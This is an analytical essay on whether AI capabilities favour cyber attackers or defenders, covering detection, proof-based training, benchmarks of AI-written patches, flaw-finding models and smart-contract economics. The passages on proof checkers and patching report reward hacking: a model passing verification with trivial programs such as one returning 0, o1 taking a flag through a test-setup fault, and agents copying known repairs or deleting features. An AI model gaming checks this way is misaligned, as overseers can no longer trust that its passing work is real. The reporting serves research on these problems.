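Saghir argues that AI will improve faster at attack than at defense because reinforcement learning needs a clean reward, and only attack has one. Running an exploit shows whether it works. But if a defender's AI dismisses an alert about a real attack, nobody may find out until the stolen data goes on sale months later, so training has no reliable score for its answer.

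In *Winning the AI Cyber Race*, Epp reaches the same conclusion from AI researcher Jason Wei's proposed rule that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. Epp writes that attackers have ready-made oracles, while defenders have to build theirs.

Human researchers may face a similar incentive. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, found that 16 surveys of AI security cite 644 papers on attacks and 518 on defences. Zhang attributes this partly to different standards of proof, since an attack paper needs only one success while reviewers expect a defence to withstand every attack. The count is weak evidence for this, because several of the surveys are about a particular kind of attack, and defence papers were in the majority at four leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS and ICML.

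Defenders detect intrusions, but they also write proofs and patches, which have very different checkers. The clean-reward argument treats all of this as one task, though Saghir's example is about detecting intrusions.

### Detecting intrusions

The argument is largely right for detection. Epp considers a company that records a million events a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is malicious. A detector that catches 99% of malicious events and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will raise about 10 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. If each alarm costs $10 for an analyst to review, the formula gives a cost of $10 / 0.001, or $10,000, per confirmed attack. Reviewing alarms also doesn't reveal attacks that raised none, so a model trained on the analysts' verdicts would learn to avoid false alarms but not to detect the attacks it had missed.

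Epp suggests that defenders build better oracles. A company can plant a fake password that no employee has reason to use, so any attempt to log in with it is almost certainly hostile. It can also replay recordings of known attacks to see whether its detector flags them. Both methods produce clear results, but only for attackers who use the fake password or repeat a known attack.

As evidence that such oracles work, Epp compares two AI systems. Google's Sec-Gemini reconstructs past intrusions from logs, and about 12% of its findings are correct. Microsoft's Project Ire classifies Windows drivers, runs them in isolation and checks its claims against the output of other tools, and 98% of the files it flags are malicious. Epp attributes the difference in accuracy to the checking, but the systems also do different jobs. A driver is a complete program that an analyst can take apart, whereas logs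 may not record what the attacker did.

### Training on a proof checker's verdicts

A proof checker also gives an immediate result, as clear as that of running an exploit. Max Tan's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, uses this result as a training reward. Tan trained a small open model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks each program against a written specification. The model made eight attempts at each problem. An attempt earned 1 point if the verifier accepted the program, 0.1 if the program only compiled, and nothing otherwise. The average score on problems outside the training set rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

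The run used about 200,000 automatic checks. At $500 each, human reviews would have cost $100 million.

However, much of the improvement came from programs that passed without solving the intended problem. One problem was supposed to be a packing puzzle, but its specification required only that the answer not be negative, so the model wrote a program that returned 0. In another, the specification contained a function that calculated the answer, and the model's program called it. Both programs met their specifications, so the verifier was right to accept them. Tan then removed problems with weak or leaky specifications, leaving 1,149 of 2,334. He also let the model make up to four attempts at each problem, with the verifier's error messages in between. With this training, the share of programs that passed rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

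Exploit training has the same weakness. OpenAI's o1 model got its flag through a fault in the test setup, and rewarding that result would have encouraged it to do so again. In both exploit and proof training, the reward is only as good as the rule that grants it. Proof checkers have an advantage because their error messages identify the step that failed, while a failed exploit may produce nothing useful.

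### When a patch is correct

Patching falls between detection and proof. Let P′ be the patched program. A correct patch has to meet two conditions:

1. For every input x, P′(x) obeys the rule R.
2. For every legitimate input, P′ still does what its users need.

The test that takes the least work is to run the original exploit again. The parser patch that rejected only a length of 65,535 would have passed it. Rerunning the exploit checks the first condition for a single input and doesn't check the second. According to *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026), a patch can also pass the developers' tests and a round of fuzzing and still leave the flaw reachable by another path.

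*P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from plexus-utils, a library that unpacks archives. A malicious archive could contain a file named "../escape.txt", which the library would write outside the folder the user had chosen. In 2016, the developers added a check that the file's full path must begin with the folder's path. This stopped the reported attack, but if the folder is /tmp/x/target, the path /tmp/x/target_EVIL/f also passes the check, even though it is in a different folder. The developers fixed this in 2025 by requiring a slash after the folder's name.

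A patch can also block too much. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes a bug that crashed PHP's range function when one of its arguments was an empty list. A patch could reject any mixture of a number and something else. That would stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests, but it would also reject a number paired with a numeral in quotation marks, which the function is supposed to accept.

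### How many AI patches are correct

A year ago, many AI patches failed the simplest test, which is whether they block the original exploit. In *VulnRepairEval* (2025), the best model passed this test in 5 of 23 cases. Current models nearly always pass it, so researchers have had to design harder tests.

In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 11 AI agents to patch 213 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. They chose flaws whose correct repair lies outside the functions listed in the crash report, so that an agent could not succeed by simply adding a check where the program crashed. On an older benchmark, about a quarter of agents' patches closely resembled the developers' published ones, so the team also moved each flaw into a newer version of its program and altered the surrounding code.

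To test the first condition, they used fuzzing to produce variants of each exploit. One method, which stays close to the original exploit's path, found a median of 33 new variants per flaw. To test the second condition, they ran harmless inputs through both the AI's version and one they had repaired by hand, compared the outputs, and ran the project's own tests.

Le and colleagues used 112 past bugs in C, C++, Go and Rust programs. Their stronger test was the one the original developers wrote for their own fix. They tried three generations of Claude, and the table shows the oldest and newest.

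| Study | Agent or model | Blocked the original exploit | Passed the stronger tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Average of 11 agents | 83.1% | 45.3% |
| | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, the best agent | 97.2% | 59.2% |
| Le and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% |

Even for the best models, between a third and two-fifths of the patches that blocked the exploit failed the stronger tests. Shen and colleagues deliberately used unusually difficult cases, but Le and colleagues got similar results without selecting for that difficulty. Some of the patches that failed Le and colleagues' tests may still be secure, because a patch fails if it handles a harmless input differently from the developers' version.

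Half of Codex's failures in *PatchBench* came from adding a narrow check near the crash, which other inputs could bypass. Other agents deleted the feature that crashed. One avoided an overflow in the network tool nDPI by removing the code that reads details of encrypted connections. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased Codex's score only from 59.2% to 61.5%. The stronger tests also miss some errors. Shen and colleagues reviewed Codex's successful patches by hand and found that 7.1% still left part of the flaw in place.

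Experts who judged patches by hand found similar problems. DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest in which AI systems found and repaired flaws. A survey of the contest, also titled *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), includes tests of two simpler agents on the same flaws. Of the patches that passed every automatic check, 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's were wrong. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the organisers accepted 31 of the 42 patches that the winning system submitted. One finalist, which fuzzed each patch for five minutes before submitting it, had none rejected, though it may have attempted easier flaws.

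The results are worse on some other tasks. Compagna (2026), of the security company Endor Labs, tested Claude Fable 5 on 200 vulnerability-fixing tasks. Its code passed the functional tests 59.8% of the time and the security tests 19.0% of the time.

### What a weak patch test costs

Patches are cheap to write but expensive to check. Shen and colleagues spent about $6,500 on more than 2,300 attempts, less than $3 each. If an expert reviews every patch for $500 and 59% are correct, each correct patch costs about $850, almost all of it for the reviews. Better automatic tests would save far more than cheaper models. But the best test in *PatchBench* compares the patch with a correct repair, which a defender facing a new flaw does not have.

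A weak test does more damage in training. If training rewarded Codex's patches for blocking the original exploit, 39% of the rewards would go to patches that fail the stronger tests. Le and colleagues warn that each of these rewards would teach the model to write more such patches. They also saw agents copy the developers' repair from the web or the project's history, which would earn a reward even under the stronger tests. The clean-reward argument therefore applies to patching as long as the reward comes from replaying one exploit.

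Defenders can sometimes prove that the patched program obeys R on every input, which covers all the variants at once. Anthropic and Theorem took this approach when Claude patched libraries from OSS-Fuzz, and each patched program required a new proof that it could not crash. The second condition is harder to prove, because a correct patch sometimes has to change the program's output even on inputs where the old program was safe. Shen and colleagues describe a flaw in the programming language mruby where the faulty code crashed on some inputs and silently gave wrong answers on others. A patch that preserved the wrong answers would satisfy a theorem that the new program gives the same output as the old one wherever the old one was safe, but it would not repair the mistake.

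### Attacking each new patch

Without a proof, a defender can at least test each patch by attacking the patched program. In *P2Patch*, one AI agent writes an exploit and another patches the program. The first agent then attacks the patched version, and every new exploit that works joins the list that the final patch must block. A separate program, rather than either agent, runs the exploits and determines whether they work. It also stops the attacker from weakening the code and the patcher from deleting the exploits. A patch gets no credit for a test that breaks down or runs out of time.

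Iranmanesh and colleagues tried this on 101 known vulnerabilities, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. In 41 runs, the attacker got past a patch that had blocked the original exploit. In four runs, the attacker was still finding new exploits in the fourth round of attack, the last the system allows.

They scored the final patches on separate exploits that neither agent had seen. The patches blocked an average of 84.7% of these exploits, compared with 78.1% when an agent patched the program in one pass. The average cost per vulnerability rose from $0.45 to $2.09. About one vulnerability in seven got a better patch, so each improvement cost roughly $12. But when the attacker finds no further exploits, this shows only that one model failed to find any within its budget.

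### Training attackers and defenders together

Self-play uses the same contest for training. An attacking agent and a defending agent compete repeatedly, and both learn from the results. This solves part of the detection problem because the training system has a record of what the attacker did. A defender that reports "all clear" during an attack immediately loses the round.

*GPT-Red* (2026) applies self-play to attacks on language models. It trains an attacker alongside several different defenders, which leads to more varied attacks. The researchers also tried attackers with fixed abilities, and found self-play the most scalable way to make the defenders more robust. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, 2026) cites earlier work that offers a possible explanation, which is that a defender trained against a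 fixed attacker can become brittle.

In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), coding agents write programs to attack or protect simulated robots. After each round, both sides can study the code they faced. The same defence program runs against every attacker, so it cannot specialise in one. Independent referees decide the result from the simulator's record, so neither side can win by misreporting what happened.

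The main limit is that the defender learns only from attacks the training attacker can produce, so success in training is evidence only about those attacks. If the attacker never sent the toy parser more than 1,500 bytes, the defender would win every round with the unrepaired parser and have no reason to change it.

Saghir calls this limit "Red bounds blue", after the usual names for attacking and defending teams. Saghir's example is SolarWinds, where attackers hid malicious code in a software company's updates. According to Saghir, no attack team was practising that technique, so self-play at the time would not have prepared anyone for it. A simulation also leaves out parts of a real network, and the network changes after training ends. Someone still has to decide how to score a defender that notices an attack late or sees only part of it.

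Saghir concludes that self-play can make defence measurably better but never show that it is complete. This is true of self-play on its own, but for a parser, the defender can use the attacking agent to expose bad patches with little effort, then ask for a proof that covers every input, including those the agent would never try. Intrusion detection currently has no such proof step, because a thief who logs in with a stolen password may do exactly what its owner would do, and nobody has a formal rule that separates the two.

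## Whether attackers or defenders gain more

An exploit is useful to whoever holds it, which counts against premise 5 of the pessimistic argument, that easy checking helps attackers more than defenders. An attacker who finds the toy parser's overflow first can use it until somebody notices, but an owner who finds it first can repair it. Schneier notes in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* that when a defender patches a flaw, attackers permanently lose the use of it.

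What matters, then, is how many flaws attackers find that defenders have missed.

### A hundred flaws

Suppose a program has N = 100 flaws. Attackers find each one with probability a and defenders with probability d, independently, and defenders immediately repair whatever they find. Attackers can use a flaw only if they found it and the defenders did not, so the expected number of usable flaws is

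N × a × (1 − d).

If both sides have equally good tools, a and d are the same:

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws attackers can expect to use | Chance that they have at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.75 | 99% |
| 50% | 25 | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 9 | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 0.99 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

Better tools for everyone therefore help attackers until each side finds half the flaws, and help defenders after that. When both sides go from finding 90% of the flaws to finding 99%, attackers find a tenth more, but defenders miss only a tenth as many.

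A defender who wants to leave attackers nothing has to go well past the halfway point. Even at 99%, attackers probably still have a usable flaw. The program's size also matters, since one with 10,000 flaws would leave them about 99.

A proof sets d to 1 for every flaw within its scope, however good the attackers are. Suppose 70 of the 100 flaws are memory errors, and the defender rules them all out by proof. If each side finds 90% of the other 30, attackers can expect to have 2.7 usable flaws instead of 9. But the chance that they have at least one is still 94%, so proving only one kind of rule mainly leaves attackers with fewer flaws to choose from.

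### Attack first, defence later

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, published essentially this model before AI could do much of the searching. In their version, one unit of effort finds one flaw on average until none are left. If attackers spend A units and defenders D, neither more than N, the attackers end up with

A × (N − D) / N

usable flaws. This is the formula above, with a = A/N and d = D/N. They call the result "OD-scaling", for offensive-then-defensive.

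They find the same pattern in ground invasions. A small army can't hold a whole border, so an invader concentrates its troops where the line is thin. The Allies did this in Normandy in 1944, after a long deception campaign had led the German army to spread its forces across many possible landing sites. With enough troops, a defender can hold every point strongly.

Increasing both sides' resources eventually favours the defender if there are a limited number of points to defend and fully defending a point defeats any attack there. Missile defence probably fails the first condition, because a ship cannot fill the sky with interceptors, so more missiles on both sides keep helping the attacker. A program that doesn't change meets both conditions, since it has finitely many flaws and attackers can't use a flaw once it is correctly repaired.

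Assuming that steady effort finds new flaws at a steady rate favors defenders. If each successful search instead turns up a random flaw, which may be one the searcher already knows, the share found after k such searches per flaw is 1 − e^(−k). Finding half the flaws takes about 0.7 searches per flaw, while finding 99% takes 4.6. Garfinkel and Dafoe considered diminishing returns and concluded that the pattern still holds. But the stage that is worst for defenders comes early, and getting well past it takes over six times as much work as reaching it.

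In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Chauvin thinks AI is now moving software from the attackers' part of this curve to the defenders'. Human experts are scarce, so each side used to examine only a small part of the world's code, which Chauvin calls sparse sampling. This is like the 5% row of the table, where attackers find five flaws and defenders have found, on average, only 0.25 of those five. Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that hunting for flaws does little to hinder attackers because this overlap is so small, and he was right about sparse sampling. Fuzzing did not change this enough, because someone has to set it up for each part of a program. An AI model can read the whole program with little preparation, which makes dense sampling possible.

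Chauvin estimates that Claude Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and tools, found 70–80% of the severe vulnerabilities in the projects it reviewed. Chauvin's reasons are that nobody had looked for flaws in most of this code, and that severe flaws are often easy to recognise once someone reads the right lines. Exceptions include race conditions and weaknesses in cryptographic protocols.

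The estimate may be too high for some projects. OpenAI's system found its 948 flaws in Linux months after Mythos Preview had scanned it. If those were the 20–30% that earlier searches had missed, the earlier searches must have found between 2,200 and 3,800 such flaws in Linux alone. By comparison, Mythos Preview had reported 6,202 serious flaws across all the open-source projects it scanned. Some of the 948 may have been already known but unrepaired, or less severe than the ones Chauvin had in mind.

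Even if Chauvin is right and defenders find 75% of the flaws, attackers who independently find 75% can still use about 19 of the 100, the same number as when each side finds 25%.

### When both sides find the same flaws

The two sides' discoveries are probably not independent, because some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose each side finds 90% of 50 easy flaws and 10% of 50 hard ones. Both still find half the flaws overall, but attackers can expect to use 9 of them instead of 25, because most of the flaws they find are easy ones, and defenders find most of those too. Chauvin expects an attacker and a defender who run the same AI model on the same code to find many of the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe also conclude that more overlap helps the defender.

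*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) raises the opposite possibility, that attackers and defenders who examine the same program may find different flaws because AI models give partly random answers. But randomness alone makes their discoveries independent at worst, which is the assumption already used in the table.

Attackers can do better by searching where defenders have not. For example, Google's OSS-Fuzz publishes reports on which parts of a project its fuzzers reach, and Chauvin notes that attackers concentrate on the other parts. In the extreme case, attackers would find the flaws that defenders missed before finding any others. Out of 100 flaws, they could then use 50 instead of 25 if each side finds half, but only 10 instead of 9 if each side finds 90%. Attackers can only use flaws that defenders have missed, so they gain little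 from choosing where to search once defenders find nearly everything.

### New code

Real programs also change. Murphy and Stone (2025) point out in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that new features bring new flaws and that even repairs can introduce them.

Suppose new code adds 10 flaws a month, and at the end of each month defenders find and repair half of the flaws present. The number left settles at 10, since 10 old flaws and 10 new ones make 20, and the defenders remove half. To keep that number down to one, they would have to find and repair 91% every month. Defenders therefore never finish, and whether they stay ahead depends on how fast they search compared with how fast programmers add flaws.

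AI can both add vulnerabilities to software and help developers find them. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Murphy and Stone quote Lohn (2025), who expects "a larger number of more complex products to defend". Schneier wrote in April 2026 that software AI produces on demand is generally full of vulnerabilities. But developers can use the same tools to search each change before release. A flaw caught then needs no public patch, and attackers may never see the code that contained it. This is why Schneier and Chauvin both expect new software to favour defenders.

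### Patches that nobody has installed

The model has so far treated finding a flaw as the same thing as repairing it. Let r be the share of the defenders' discoveries for which a working patch has reached a particular machine. Attackers can then use

N × a × (1 − d × r)

flaws on that machine. If both sides find 90% of the flaws, attackers can use 9 when r is 1, but almost 50 when r is one half. A faulty patch lowers r as surely as a missing one, and many AI-written patches still fail demanding tests.

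The best public figures on repairs come from Anthropic, which had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source projects by 22 May 2026. Developers had patched 75 of them, or 14%. If r is 14%, attackers who find 90% of the 100 flaws could use about 79 of them.

Anthropic gives three reasons for this early count. Developers were still early in the 90 days they normally have before a flaw becomes public. Some may also have repaired flaws without announcing it. The third reason, which is harder to fix, is that volunteers who maintain open-source software already had more reports than they could handle. Several asked Anthropic to slow down, and a further 827 confirmed flaws were still waiting to be reported. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. If this average includes only flaws already patched, it leaves out the slowest cases.

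Companies that repair their own code can move faster. In the first three weeks of Anthropic's Claude Security product, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities.

Once a patch exists, users have to install it, while attackers can turn it into an exploit, as an open-weight model did with Firefox patches for about $1,000 each. If attackers can do this with every patch, a machine whose owner doesn't install them is exposed to everything that either side has found:

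| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders never search | Usable flaws on an updated machine | Usable flaws on a machine that is not updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| 90% | 90 | 9 | 99 |

So the same discovery can protect one user and endanger another. Chauvin expects this to make 2026 and 2027 rough, even though the software itself is getting safer.

Many machines are repaired late or never. Guo and colleagues cite an average of 471 days for hospital systems to deploy a repair. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Waiting can be sensible because an update can break other software, as a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike did on a huge scale in 2024. Some old industrial and household devices cannot accept updates at all.

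A shortage of skilled attackers has protected many of these machines. In 2025, about 4,000 newly published vulnerabilities were rated critical, but CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, added only about 240 to its list of those that attackers were known to be exploiting. Chauvin attributes most of the difference to attackers lacking the time to exploit the rest. Murphy and Stone argue that badly protected companies relied on not being worth an expert's effort. If AI does most of the work, attacking them becomes worthwhile. Murphy and Stone add that the part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's result that favors defenders assumes that defenders invest, which many of these companies do not.

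Proving a program safe before release avoids much of this delay, because flaws that the proof rules out never need a patch, but it does not help the old devices already in use.

### Failed attempts and layers of defence

Attackers can also use unreliable AI sooner than defenders can. Guo and colleagues point out that an attacker whose attempt fails can usually adjust it and try again, or try another target. A defender who installs a bad patch may take down a hospital's records system, so defenders have to check each change before deploying it.

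Lohn collected nine arguments from the literature that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. The first list includes "Attackers only need one success" and the second includes "Attackers must penetrate all defenses". Both can be true, because a single successful attack may require several flaws. Stuxnet, the program that attacked Iran's nuclear plant at Natanz, used four Windows flaws that Microsoft did not know about.

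Suppose an attacker has to get through two layers of defence, each with 100 flaws of its own. If both sides find 99% of the flaws in each layer, the attacker has a 63% chance of having a usable flaw in a given layer and a 40% chance of having one in both. If they find 99.9%, those chances fall to almost 10% and 0.9%. If they find 90%, the attacker almost certainly has a way through both. Extra layers of this kind therefore help most when each one is already good.

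Failed attempts may also hurt attackers. Defenders can watch their own networks, another advantage on Lohn's list, and a clumsy attempt may alert them. Lohn concludes that cyber conflict has too many aspects for a single answer about whether AI will favour attack or defence.

### The economics of smart contracts

Smart contracts make it possible to compare attackers' and defenders' gains in dollars. Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, built a system called A1, which gives a language model tools for reading a contract and testing exploits on a copy of the blockchain. They tried it on 36 contracts that thieves had already attacked. A1 produced working exploits for 26 of them with at least one model. Those exploits were worth $9.33 million in total, but one contract accounted for $8.59 million of that.

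They then calculated what happens if attackers and defenders both use such a system. A scan costs $3, one contract in 1,000 has an exploitable flaw, and each side has an even chance of finding it first. An attacker who wins takes the full value V of the exploit. A defender who wins reports the flaw and receives a reward of 10% of V. The expected profits per scan are:

- for the attacker, 0.001 × V/2 − $3, which is zero at V = $6,000
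- for the defender, 0.001 × V/10 × 1/2 − $3, which is zero at V = $60,000

Attackers would target contracts worth between $6,000 and $60,000, but defenders who are paid for reporting flaws would not. The difference also compounds, because both sides can spend what they earn on more scans. Finding one vulnerable contract takes about 1,000 scans, or $3,000. An attacker who steals $100,000 can pay for another 33,000 scans, while a defender who earns $10,000 for reporting the same flaw can pay for 3,300.

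This argument is good on rewards but weaker on defence. The tenfold gap comes entirely from assuming that defenders are outsiders who earn a tenth of what they save. The contract's owner could lose all of V, so in the same race the owner breaks even at $6,000, like the attacker. An owner who scans the contract before publishing it doesn't have to race anyone and breaks even at $3,000. The calculation also leaves out the time people spend reviewing findings and the thief's risk of arrest.

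Cheaper AI would make small contracts worth scanning for both attackers and defenders, but it would not close the gap in their rewards. At 30 cents a scan, the break-even value falls to $600 for attackers and $6,000 for defenders. Gervais and Zhou conclude that balancing the two sides would require paying defenders close to the full value of an exploit or cutting their costs tenfold.

They also used past attacks to simulate how a late start affects A1's chance of producing an exploit before the real attacker did. With OpenAI's o3-pro, the chance was 46.5% if the scan began as soon as the flaw appeared, and 21.0% if it began a week later. (Their abstract gives a steeper fall, from 86–89% to 6–21%, but only the second range accounts for the models sometimes failing to build an exploit.) Delay may do more harm now, since attackers' tools have improved quickly. According to Anthropic, the simulated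 revenue from exploits of recently attacked contracts roughly doubled every 1.3 months over the year up to Claude Opus 4.5.

### A contest between AI teams

A direct test of attack against defence comes from *Cybersecurity AI*. In each of 23 matches, two teams received identical vulnerable machines and had 15 minutes to protect their own and break into the other. Each team had one attacking and one defending agent, both running Claude Sonnet 4. The results depend heavily on what counts as a successful defence:

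| Result | Share of the 46 teams |
|---|---|
| The attacking agent got into the other machine | 28.3% |
| The defending agent patched at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| It patched a flaw and kept the machine's services running | 23.9% |
| It did both, and nobody broke in | 15.2% |

Defenders were significantly more successful under the loosest definition. Under the two stricter ones, the differences from the attackers' 28.3% were not statistically significant.

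That does not show that the two sides are equal. With only 46 teams, the 13-point difference in the last row could easily be chance, but the data are also roughly compatible with attackers being almost 30 points ahead. The strictest definition is also hard on defenders, because it counts a team that patched nothing as a failure even if nobody broke in. Attackers got into only 13 of the 46 machines, and the most common result was a draw in which neither team captured anything and all services stayed up.

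The defending agents had full administrative control of their machines, while the attackers started with only a network address. This advantage is realistic, since owners normally control their own systems. But a 15-minute match leaves out most of what makes real defence slow, such as getting a patch to thousands of customers. The model dates from May 2025 and is far weaker than current ones at both attack and defence.

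### Why most forecasts have attackers gaining first

Guo and colleagues expected attackers to gain more in the short term because repairs are slow, attackers can tolerate failure, and defensive tools, such as programs that find flaws, are also useful for attack. The last point is true, but defenders can use attack tools too. The argument about slow repairs has held up better, as Anthropic's figures from a year later show.

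The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) similarly concludes that AI will probably favour attackers in the near term but could make defence fundamentally stronger later. AI can greatly speed up the steps of an attack, such as looking for targets and finding flaws. Defensive work is harder to speed up because several teams often have to coordinate, and a hasty change can cause damage. The report compares the present to the late 1990s, when people connected computers to the internet much faster than they learned to secure them.

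This explanation also shows why premise 5 is partly right. Easy checking helps both attackers and defenders find flaws faster. But attackers can also easily check their next step, making the exploit work, while defenders must find out whether a patch will disrupt thousands of different systems, which no quick test can show. Attackers currently benefit more where owners update their machines slowly or never. If developers search their software for flaws before release, easy checking could well help defenders more.

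Anthropic expects defenders to gain in the end because developers will catch flaws before release. It has an interest in this prediction, since it sells the models that would find the flaws, but it also warns that the period before then is dangerous. Its policy is to give defenders its strongest models first. In the model with 100 flaws, attackers can use 5 if defenders find 90% of the flaws and attackers find 50%, but they can use 45 if the percentages are swapped.

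Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes the next stage of this policy. Customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code and propose patches, but they receive only the results and cannot ask the model for an exploit. A person must approve each patch. Anthropic is also giving $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software. Any lead this gives defenders lasts only until attackers get similar models elsewhere.

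Schneier is optimistic about new software but less sure about old software, because patching often requires a broader understanding of a system than finding a flaw does. If AI can find flaws in old systems but not reliably repair them, Schneier expects attackers to concentrate on those systems. Defenders could still use AI to block attacks before they reach the vulnerable program. If software became nearly free of flaws, attackers would turn to deceiving people and stealing passwords. Chauvin likewise thinks AI-run intrusions into live networks may remain a serious problem long after new software flaws become scarce.

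### Whether very capable attackers leave only proof

Tegmark and Omohundro are much less willing to rely on better searches for flaws. They argue that if a system has not been proven safe, malicious AI at or above human level will very probably find its flaws and exploit them. A proof would protect against such AI because no attacker, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible.

In the model, such an attacker has a = 1 and can use every flaw that the defenders missed. If defenders have a 99% chance of finding each of 100 flaws, the attacker still has a 63% chance of finding a way in. If defenders have equally capable AI, d could also be close to 1. That may be good enough for an online shop, which can recover from an occasional break-in. It is less reassuring for nuclear weapons and laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, which Tegmark and Omohundro want to secure first,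 because a single break-in there could be catastrophic.

They also want proofs about physical devices such as drones and DNA synthesis machines, but the prospects there are much worse. Proving that a synthesis machine will never make anything harmful would require an exact mathematical description of what any DNA sequence could do in a human body, and biologists are far from having one. No drone on sale comes with a proof that it cannot crash, although such a proof would be worth a great deal to its maker.

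Software is better suited to proof because a program is an exact set of instructions, and AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. But defenders still have to choose the right rule for the software to obey. Tegmark and Omohundro write that it is "quite easy" to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. A thief who has tricked an employee into revealing a password has valid credentials, so a system proven to obey this rule would let the thief in.
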